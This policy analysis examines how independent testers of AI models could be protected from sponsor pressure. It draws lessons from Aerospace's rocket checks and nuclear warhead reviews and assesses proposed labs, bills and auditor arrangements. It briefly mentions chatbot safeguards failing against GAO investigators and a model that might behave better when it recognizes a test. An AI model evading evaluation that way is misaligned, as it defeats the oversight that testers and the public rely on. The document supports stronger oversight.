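GAO, which works for Congress, has done better. Besides auditing the cuts at the Pentagon testing office, it has tested commercial chatbots itself, and it doesn't answer to the agencies that buy or promote these chatbots. In November 2026, it publicly reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

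That investigation concerned products already on the market, so it can't replace tests of unreleased models. But GAO could also audit the classified process. With access to the NSA's records, GAO could check whether the NSA had applied the same threshold to every company, retested models after major changes, and told developers about the faults it found. GAO could publish its findings on all three points without revealing the threshold or any test questions.

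## What independent checks on rockets and nuclear warheads show

The government began testing AI models only a few years ago, so there is little evidence of whether its testers will report bad news. It has relied for much longer on institutions it sponsors to check rockets and nuclear warheads, whose failures can also be disastrous. The Aerospace Corporation, which operates an FFRDC for the Air Force, checks rockets before they carry military and spy satellites. The directors of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia report each year on whether the country's nuclear warheads still work.

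### How Aerospace checks a rocket

The company that builds a rocket analyzes and tests it, and Aerospace then checks that work and repeats some of it. *LVM Confidence Factor* (Conley 2024) lists about 500 tasks for validating a rocket's design and about 200 that recur with each launch.

Every task has a grade from 0 to 5 for how deeply Aerospace examines the company's work. Suppose the company calculates that a fuel tank can withstand 25% more vibration than it will meet in flight. At grade 5, Aerospace's engineers build their own model of the tank and do the whole calculation themselves, so they could discover that the company had underestimated the vibration. At grade 3, they do a limited analysis that relies largely on the company's assumptions. At grade 2, they only review the company's documents, and at grade 0, they suspend the task.

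Aerospace's work supports a government certification that the rocket is fit to fly, but Aerospace doesn't decide whether to launch. The NRO, which operates US spy satellites, describes a process in which reviewers resolve the known technical problems and the government accepts or reduces the remaining risks. Officials can therefore launch despite a known risk. The NRO also has a second team of its own. According to Freitag and Higuera (2007), in *The Role of Independent Assessments for Mission Readiness*, that team concentrates on departures from the rocket's normal design and production, such as changes the rocket company made without enough testing.

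Aerospace has a firmer say over how thorough the checks are. The Space Force can lower a task's grade only if its chief engineer and Aerospace's chief engineer both agree and a control board then approves the change. An official in a hurry therefore can't make a check less thorough over Aerospace's objection.

### The Titan losses and the cuts that came before them

The Air Force lost three satellites on Titan IV rockets in less than nine months. The details come from Spires (2022), in *Assured Access*.

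| Date | Satellite | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 1998 | Electronic eavesdropping | An electrical short made the guidance computer pitch the rocket down, 40 seconds after liftoff |
| April 9, 1999 | Missile warning | Badly applied tape kept a connector from releasing, so the upper stage didn't separate properly |
| April 30, 1999 | Military communications | A misplaced decimal point in the software led to the wrong orbit |

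A panel under Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, started work within days of the third loss. The Institute for Defense Analyses issued the panel's report that November. The panel blamed engineering and workmanship errors but also criticized the Air Force. New rockets were due in a few years, and the panel found that both government and industry had adopted a "going out of business" mindset about the old ones. The Air Force's in-house launch support had shrunk by nearly 66% over five years. Lockheed Martin, which built the Titan, had also significantly cut quality control and engineering.

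The Air Force cut back technical advice that it later needed. It had lost many of the people who might have warned it about the Titan, though it isn't known to have suppressed a warning. It lost them more gradually than the Pentagon testing office lost the institute's analysts in 2025.

From August 1993 to August 1998, Titan IV, Atlas II and Delta II rockets flew 88 missions with one failure. That record gave officials little reason to stop cutting staff, because anyone who judged the staff by it could have concluded that the Air Force had never needed so many people.

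The Air Force chief of staff ordered two commands to act on the recommendations soon after the panel's final briefing. In a statement carried by Spaceflight Now (1999), the service acknowledged that engineering and workmanship problems had contributed to all three losses. Aerospace developed its present list of launch checks in response to the review. The panel also persuaded the Air Force to watch the next generation of rockets more closely than it had planned, although a follow-up review in 2001 acknowledged doubts about whether the service would commit the resources.

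A sponsored institution published an unwelcome answer, and the sponsor acted on it. But by then the Air Force had publicly lost three expensive satellites, and the president had asked for an explanation. The case is weaker evidence about what happens to a warning that comes before any failure.

### Whether the checks made the difference

From 2000 until their retirement, the same three types of rocket flew 105 times without a failure. Thomas Moorman, a retired general who led two major studies of military launches, later called the 1999 review "one of the most useful study efforts ever."

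How impressive that record is depends on what it is compared with. The panel counted 12 failures in 200 launches over 12 years, a rate of 6%. If that rate had continued, the chance of 105 successes in a row would have been 0.94¹⁰⁵, or about 0.15%. But if the rockets had returned to their earlier record of one failure in 88 flights, the chance would have been about 30%. Neither baseline is entirely fair, since the first includes older versions of the rockets and the second stops just before the run of losses. The launches clearly became more reliable than they had been in 1998 and 1999, but perhaps not much more reliable than in the good years before.

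Other things changed at about the same time. A separate panel had found that Lockheed Martin's space and missile division was skimping on quality control to save money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Finds Deep Flaws in Key Lockheed Unit* (1999). Better work in the company's factories may therefore explain part of the improvement. The next generation of rockets, Atlas V and Delta IV, had simpler designs and a standard connection between rocket and satellite. Richard McKinney, who ran that program, gives much of the credit to close government scrutiny of the designs, which the companies had completed before the 1999 panel began.

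A Delta IV Heavy test flight in 2004 left a dummy satellite short of its intended orbit because the engines cut off early. Spires overlooks this flight in calling the new rockets' record from 2002 to 2019 perfect.

Vic Whitehead, who ran space launch systems at Lockheed Martin during the Titan failures, rejects the panel's explanation. He blames simple errors by experienced people, not a lack of government oversight. By his count, 20 to 30 reviews, some by a joint government and Aerospace team, had cleared the first Titan that failed. Whitehead has an interest in defending his company, but if he is right, independent checkers examined that rocket and missed the fault.

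A list of the faults that Aerospace caught after the manufacturer missed them would be much better evidence than the launch record. It would show what Aerospace's checks added, whereas a launch could succeed entirely because of the manufacturer's work.

### Falcon, Vulcan and the value of a substitute

The government is again cutting back its checks because of a good record, though more carefully than in the 1990s. By late 2024 Aerospace had reassessed 177 recurring tasks for SpaceX's Falcon rockets. It reduced the depth of 115 and suspended four, which helped the program keep up with a growing number of launches. Engineers rate their confidence in each task on six conditions, including design margins, flight experience and the quality of testing.

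Conley acknowledges that reducing these tasks could lead Aerospace to miss a new problem that affects many parts of the rocket, and its engineers to lose the skills to solve the hardest problems. To guard against this, Aerospace periodically does the reduced tasks in depth again. The Air Force seems to have had no such routine for the Titan.

Aerospace planned to keep every check at its original depth for several missions of Vulcan, a newer rocket from United Launch Alliance. The U.S. Space Force certified Vulcan for national security launches in March 2025. *US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket* (2026) reports that a solid booster had malfunctioned on two of Vulcan's first four flights by early 2026. The main engines compensated both times and the missions succeeded, but the Space Force stopped putting its satellites on Vulcan. By October it had moved six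 launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

Vulcan flew again on November 15, 2026, and failed about ten minutes after liftoff (Smith 2026, *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*, published that day). The rocket was carrying 40 of Amazon's communications satellites (Aviation Week 2026, *Vulcan Rocket Fails During Return To Flight Carrying Amazon Satellites*). It was the first mission ULA had ever lost (Aviation Week 2026, *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*).

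The loss shows that certification is a poor guarantee for a rocket with few flights. Aerospace's full mission checks are for national security launches, so the loss doesn't show that those checks failed. The Space Force's earlier decision is more encouraging. It acted on a fault that hadn't yet led to the loss of one of its satellites, and it could do so because SpaceX was able to take the work. An agency with only one usable rocket would have had a strong reason to call two successful missions good enough. Similarly, the Defense Department should find it easier to accept a bad report on one language model when it has two others on the same platform.

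### The yearly letters on the warheads

The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so officials check warheads through a yearly assessment that draws on inspections of stored weapons, computer models and data from old tests. Section 6117 of Title 10, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, requires the assessment and sets a fixed timetable. It replaced a similar section of Title 50 in December 2025.

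| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1 | The head of each weapons laboratory reports to the energy secretary, and the commander of US nuclear forces reports to the defense secretary |
| February 1 | The two secretaries send every report to the president "without change," with any comments of their own |
| March 15 | The president forwards the reports to Congress |
| March 30 | If the president hasn't done so, the laboratory heads and the commander brief the defense committees themselves |

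A secretary can add a rebuttal to a report but can't edit it. Even a president who delays the written report can't lawfully stop Congress from hearing what it contains.

The law also sets the questions, so the NNSA cannot avoid bad news by asking narrower ones. For each type of weapon, the responsible officials must assess matters such as safety, reliability and performance, and say whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem. They must also report anything that hurt their ability to make these assessments. For instance, if the NNSA cut inspections of an aging warhead and the laboratory could no longer assess it properly, the laboratory's director would have to tell the president.

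Livermore and Los Alamos each have lead responsibility for particular warheads, and the law requires each to have its conclusions reviewed by its rival. The head of each of the three nuclear weapons laboratories must appoint a "red team" that includes experts from the other two. If Los Alamos concluded that a plastic part in one of its warheads would last another ten years, the Livermore members might ask whether the samples came from the warmest storage sites, and whether the computer model has ever predicted aging correctly. The red team gives its findings to the laboratory's director, who must summarize and discuss them in the report.

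The law requires red teams but lets the NNSA decide whether to also set up a "dual validation team" from the laboratory that doesn't lead on a warhead. That team does its own calculations and experiments, with access to the inspection and test data for every weapon in the stockpile. Its check is more thorough than a red team's, and the difference is roughly that between grades 2 and 5 on Aerospace's scale. Another provision of the U.S. Code calls for mechanisms to give each laboratory full access to all weapons data, so that the peer review can be rigorous.

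A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, bars anyone from punishing or constraining a laboratory director for giving professional views on the stockpile to the president, the National Security Council or Congress. Until Congress extended the ban to everyone in 2013, it applied only to the president's representatives, according to the section's amendment history. The protection still covers only directors and a few senior officials, not the engineer who first notices a fault and has to persuade a manager to pass it on.

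On paper, this is the strongest protection for unwelcome advice of any arrangement described so far. It is much harder to tell whether it works, because the law requires the submissions to be classified and the public hears mainly the laboratories' own summaries. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence* quotes an official who says the laboratory gives the nation's leaders confidence in the stockpile "every year." These yearly assurances could mean that the warheads are sound or that the reviewers are too lenient.

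A laboratory has mixed incentives when it checks its own warheads. Finding a fault is embarrassing, but it may also win the laboratory years of work fixing it.

### The protective features, compared with AI testing

Four features helped protect judgment in these cases, though neither case has all of them in full.

| Feature | Rockets | Warheads | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to report | Checks follow Space Force procedure | Yearly, with set questions | Sponsors mostly decide what testers report |
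| A second institution | Aerospace checks the manufacturer | Rival laboratories challenge each other | Occasional joint tests |
| Access to the decision-maker | Aerospace's chief engineer sits on the review board | Reports reach the president unaltered | Varies with the sponsor |
| Visible failure | Usually within minutes | Almost never | Often hidden |

A yearly duty to report suits warheads because the stockpile has only a few types, and they change slowly. An AI model released in January may be out of date by December, so a similar duty for AI would have to apply to each major release. Secrecy needn't prevent such reports. A 2024 law requires a weapons laboratory director to notify Congress within 15 days of deciding that a federal regulation could hamper efforts to maintain the stockpile without nuclear test explosions. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

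The government can easily bring in a second institution when it owns everything involved. It can order Los Alamos to open its files to Livermore, but it has no general power to make an AI developer give an unreleased model to two laboratories. Private ownership doesn't always prevent independent checks, however. The makers of Atlas V and Delta IV owned their rockets and sold launches as a service, yet McKinney's staff could log into both companies' computers and sit in on any meeting. The companies agreed to this while competing for Air Force contracts worth more than $1 billion each. An AI developer with millions of other customers has less reason to accept such terms.

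Developers also have reason to ask who else will see their secrets. McKinney's office kept the two companies' data in separate rooms, but investigators later found nearly 25,000 pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents at Boeing. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official, went to prison after admitting that she gave Boeing confidential pricing information and inflated contracts in return for jobs for herself and two relatives. Spires doesn't connect Aerospace with either leak, so an AI developer might reasonably worry more about the officials who handle its data than about the FFRDC that tests its model.

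Centers that test AI could easily be given the same say over the depth of their checks that Aerospace has. The office that wanted a language model to summarize intelligence reports, for example, thought of leaving long reports out of the test to save time. If the center's chief engineer had to agree to any such cut, the office could still buy the model it preferred, but it couldn't make the test easier on its own.

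The Falcon method could also help testers keep up with frequent releases. Suppose a center has 60 tests for a language model, and each takes one person two days in full or half a day in a shorter form. Running them all in full would take 120 working days for every release. The center could instead run the 15 most important tests in full each time, along with five of the others in rotation, and use the short form for the remaining 40. That would take 60 working days, or three weeks for four people, and every test would be run in full at least once every nine releases. The method is riskier for AI than for rockets, because a new model may behave in ways that its predecessor's record doesn't predict. A major new model should probably start as Vulcan did, with every check done in full.

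Visible failure is the hardest feature to reproduce in AI testing. The Titan losses forced the Air Force to listen within days, but people may never notice that a model leaves an important fact out of 4% of its summaries. In this respect AI resembles warheads more than rockets, and warhead assessments are the case where outsiders know least about how good the reviewers are.

A sponsor could partly make up for this by planting faults. It could give a center ten models that another laboratory had tampered with, such as the image sharpeners that Oak Ridge built, and count how many the testers found. If they missed six, their clean report on a new commercial model would be very weak evidence that it had no faults.

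## Proposals for a formal role, compared with other evaluators

Aerospace has an established role in the Space Force's procedure for certifying rockets, but no FFRDC appears to have a similar role in the government's testing of frontier models before release. The Federation of American Scientists has published two proposals to create one. The first would use existing Defense Department centers, and the second would set up a new laboratory at the Commerce Department.

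### Defense centers as second testers

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA helps set the secret standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal would have the Defense Department appoint qualified FFRDCs to assess models before the director decides.

Suppose the NSA gave models one hour for each of 20 hacking tasks and treated any model that solved at least 10 as dangerous. A new model that solved 6 would pass, even if it could solve 13 with a day for each task. A center that chose its own time limits could discover that the result depended on the time allowed.

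Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor tests the service and officials decide whether to authorize it. A cloud company normally pays its own FedRAMP assessor. Liu's version removes that conflict of interest because the Defense Department would pay the FFRDC. But an AI developer couldn't easily dispute a finding based on a threshold it isn't allowed to see, while a cloud company can dispute a FedRAMP finding because the security requirements are published.

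Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. If testing one model took ten people a month of full-time work, or about one staff-year, testing 20 models a year would take about 20 of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense centers, though finding the right ten people would be harder.

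Time is a tighter limit. If the NSA took 20 days of the order's 30-day window and then handed the model to a center, the center would have 10. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Theo Bearman, who warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. The two teams could work at the same time, but then either the developer would have to trust a second institution with an unreleased model, or the center's staff would have to use the NSA's copy on the NSA's machines.

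The most serious objection is that the centers would be checking an agency inside their own sponsor's department. Another comes from the federation itself, whose case for a new laboratory rests partly on the Software Engineering Institute's concentration on defense work, although Liu names the same institute as a suitable assessor. The two positions are compatible if the institute tests only hacking skills, which it knows well, but would conflict if the government later extended the order to biological weapons or loss of control. Bearman recommends extending it to biological and other dangers.

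Officials could also overrule a center without anyone outside the process knowing. Liu's plan would be stronger if the center could send its dissent to Congress, as the weapons laboratories' directors can send their assessments.

Liu's second recommendation is that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners," the companies that get early access to a powerful model so they can strengthen their defenses. A power company, for example, could then see whether it qualified or why it was rejected. This recommendation would be easier to carry out than the first because it would need no access to any model and would reveal nothing about the secret benchmark.

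### A National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal is a National AI Laboratory, an FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department. It would study how to measure AI models, test them for security weaknesses, develop standards, and advise on exports. The federation describes two possible sizes.

The smaller version, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would employ dozens of researchers and support staff. It might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as Commerce's existing cybersecurity center. It could do some useful evaluations but not everything Commerce needs.

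The federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per person. That amount includes offices and equipment, yet it is less than the top salary alone at CAISI. A laboratory that wanted to hire experienced frontier-model researchers would probably need fewer people or a larger budget.

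It wouldn't have to train its own frontier models, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers can run most evaluations on existing models, though the federation expects the computing for even this to cost millions of dollars a year.

The federation estimates that a new center takes 12 to 18 months from public notice to full operation. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House's procurement office would have to review the plan. That is slow for AI, but a center meant to last for decades could still be worth the wait.

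The laboratory's mission is the weakest part of the proposal. The federation wants the laboratory to identify dangers in American models and also to help American companies sell those models abroad. Suppose the laboratory found that a leading American model leaked customers' data more often than a Chinese rival. Publishing the result would protect customers but hurt the exports it was supposed to support. Commerce could reduce this conflict by leaving export promotion out of the sponsoring agreement.

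Commerce must also show that it has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The federation says CAISI would supply it. But CAISI is short of the same experts the laboratory is supposed to attract, and both would recruit from the same small pool. Expanding CAISI instead would avoid the wait for a new institution, but federal pay limits and hiring rules would still apply.

The federation acknowledges other problems with FFRDCs. After complaints about how the Energy Department managed its laboratories, the department increased its oversight, which then drew complaints of micromanagement. Critics have also accused some centers of drifting beyond their original missions. A laboratory with responsibilities as varied as measurement science and export controls would be especially vulnerable to this.

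### What Congress might assign

Four proposals in Congress would give the government much more power over testing than either of the federation's plans.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | An Energy Department program | Developers must take part before deploying an advanced model | Introduced in September 2025, apparently no vote |
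| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The commerce secretary could block a model | Discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Put forward in the House without its original Republican co-leader |

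The bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would do the most to give the national laboratories a formal role. It puts the energy secretary in charge of the testing program, and the secretary would probably turn to the laboratories for the work. The program would include classified tests, and a developer that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Mandatory testing would solve the problem of voluntary access, but it would be run by a department that promotes the same companies' models through the Genesis Mission.

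The two senators asked for a vote in September 2026, after swarms of AI agents broke into public websites. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The other three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. Companies often use their most capable models internally long before release, as Joe O'Brien of IAPS points out, so a test just before release would miss that period. Most of the act's measures wouldn't start until 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

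The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts could leave FFRDCs with less to do. If Congress created a market of approved private testers, those firms could argue that ordinary model evaluation no longer needed an FFRDC. The argument would be much weaker for tests that use weapons secrets.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help because they lead three of the four efforts. But President Trump could veto a bill, and in September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

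### Testers inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but a developer can also let in a private assessor without a new law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is the kind of organization that would suit this role. An assessor who stays for months can watch how a company uses a model before its release and ask engineers about faults. That would ease the shortage of time Bearman describes.

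How much the public learns from an assessment depends on the agreement between the assessor and the developer. If the developer can veto the report, an unwelcome finding may never be published. The finding can still come out if the developer may remove only confidential details, but the developer could claim that an embarrassing fact is confidential. The agreement could guard against this by letting the assessor say how much the developer removed and whether the cuts changed the conclusions.

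METR relies mainly on donations, so it wouldn't lose a paying customer over an unfavorable report, but it could lose access to the developer's next model. Its staff also can't judge whether an answer about a warhead is correct. Even a good small team at one company can examine only part of what that company does.

### Auditors whom the developers hire

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump, which he called "morally binding." Each company promised to hire an "independent external auditor" to check its safety controls, and promised to set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

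The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that they have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first board review by the end of January, but that the auditors have no deadline to finish. An auditor hired on December 31 could have few findings to report to the board a month later.

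Financial auditing is the obvious model. A public company in the United States pays the firm that audits its accounts, but a committee of independent directors hires the firm, and a separate oversight board inspects the firm's work. The accord includes a similar committee but doesn't appear to provide for anyone to inspect the auditors, so a developer could hire a lenient firm without breaking any rule.

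Anthropic has proposed a stricter version to Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes reporting that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

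The duty to report is an improvement because a developer couldn't hide the most serious findings. The rule on payment is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator could receive its full fee for a harsh report and still lose the next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. Congress could prevent this by having Commerce assign evaluators to developers or by giving evaluators terms of several years.

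Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord, is also the under secretary who approves the reviews on which the Defense centers' renewals depend. If a center that Liu nominated reported that a company had broken its promises under the accord, the report could embarrass an official with power over the center's future.

### Government staff, British testers and joint projects

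CAISI's employees can test models before release under voluntary agreements with five developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). As civil servants, they have better job protection than a contractor's engineers, but they are closer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine than a written order because it may leave few records.

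Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government, but it is the US government that buys and promotes most of these models. The institute depends on the same developers for early access. It studied Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with CAISI, but that study doesn't show whether it would report as openly on a developer whose cooperation it needed.

An American agency can't rely completely on the British institute. British ministers set its priorities and could cut its budget, and they might hesitate to publish a finding that would cause a dispute with the US government.

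DualChem, the benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, came from a research agreement between Scale AI and CAISI. The government chose the subject and Scale did much of the work. By law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities to such an agreement but not money, so the government got the test cheaply. However, the partners took 20 months to release the benchmark after announcing their agreement in February 2025.

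FedScoop reports that Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question offered little benefit and much risk, but found no such pattern. A developer could use this finding to improve its safeguards without seeing any of the secret questions.

Scale also has interests that an FFRDC couldn't have. It told FedScoop that it could build similar tests "over and over again" for the government, so DualChem is partly an advertisement. Meta, which builds AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Nobody has shown that this affected the benchmark, but the government would need an outside check before using Scale's scores to choose between Meta's model and a competitor's.

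NIST's AI Technology Evaluation keeps more of the work inside the government because NIST supplies the hidden data used to grade the models, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). It can compare every model on the same terms. But its first tests cover image analysis in science, not weapons or hacking, so an agency would learn little about either from a good score.

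### The arrangements side by side

| Tester | Who pays | Who grants access to the model | Who may publish | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC or national laboratory | Mainly the sponsor | The developer before release, or an agency that has bought the model | Usually the sponsor decides | The sponsor |
| CAISI's staff | Congress, through Commerce | The developer | CAISI, if the administration allows it | The administration, Congress or the developer |
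| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The developer | The institute | The British government or the developer |
| Embedded nonprofit assessor, such as METR | Donors, in METR's case | The developer | Depends on the agreement with the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Private auditor under the accord | The developer | The developer | No public right in the accord | The developer |
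| Scale and CAISI (DualChem) | Each partner covers its own costs | No special access needed for models on sale | Scale published it | Either partner |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | NIST | Whoever submits the model | NIST | NIST |

The access column lists the developer most often. Testers with government funding and a promise that they may publish still depend on developers for access. Only a law like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the SAFE AI Act would give testers access to an unreleased model if its developer refused.

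The FFRDCs' main weakness is that one sponsor controls their funding, the questions they study and usually their reports. Adding a second FFRDC wouldn't help much if both had the same sponsor. A private auditor has the same problem with the developer, which hires it, gives it access and can replace it.

### A combination that would cover more

The best partner for an FFRDC is therefore a tester that depends on different people. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at both hacking and chemistry. If the developer had let METR's staff work inside the company for months, they could examine how the company used the model internally and publish their findings. An FFRDC or weapons laboratory could test the model against secrets that METR can't see. CAISI could run the ordinary tests and publish scores that let buyers compare the model with others.

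If the sponsor told the laboratory to leave out an inconvenient danger, METR might still report it. If the developer denied METR access to part of the company, CAISI could still find some of the resulting faults in the finished model. Dangers that only people with secret knowledge can recognize could still go unreported, because METR and CAISI might both miss them and the sponsor could keep the laboratory's warning to itself. The British institute could add another government's check on hacking, but an independent check on answers to nuclear questions would have to come from a second weapons laboratory.

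The testers would need to write their own questions and reach their first conclusions separately. They should then compare results, because METR might have found that the model behaved better when it recognized a test, which would cast doubt on the laboratory's score too.

The parts of this combination differ greatly in cost.

| Arrangement | How soon it could start | What the developer would have to allow |
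|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | By the end of 2026 under the accord | Whatever it agrees to show |
| Embedded assessor | As soon as a developer and an assessor agree on terms | Long-term access to staff, internal systems and unreleased models |
| Defense FFRDC as second tester | Probably months, for a decision and a task order | Another institution's use of an unreleased model |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | About 18 months after it became law | Government staff inside the company |
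| National AI Laboratory | 12 to 18 months after public notice | Voluntary access, unless Congress required it |

Embedded assessors cost the government least but require the most trust from a developer, because a person with wide access could leak or steal its secrets. The companies would also have to share a small pool of qualified people. Placing six at each company that signed the accord would take 36 people, and few organizations can spare that many experienced evaluators. Staff at an FFRDC would see less of the company, but they could have clearances and a legal duty to protect what they saw.

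If the NSA, CAISI and an FFRDC tested a model one after another for ten days each, they would use the order's whole 30-day window and leave the developer no time for repairs. If they worked at the same time, they could finish in about two weeks, leaving two weeks for repairs and a second test, but the developer would have to supply enough computing power for all three at once. A faster release would leave less time for both testing and repairs.

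Federal agencies could start some of this without waiting for Congress. A contract for a frontier model could require the vendor to give an FFRDC access before each major update, host an embedded assessor, and give the agency the assessor's full report. Vendors that wanted the sale would have a reason to accept. The requirement wouldn't apply to developers that don't sell to the government, and an agency in a hurry to buy could leave it out.
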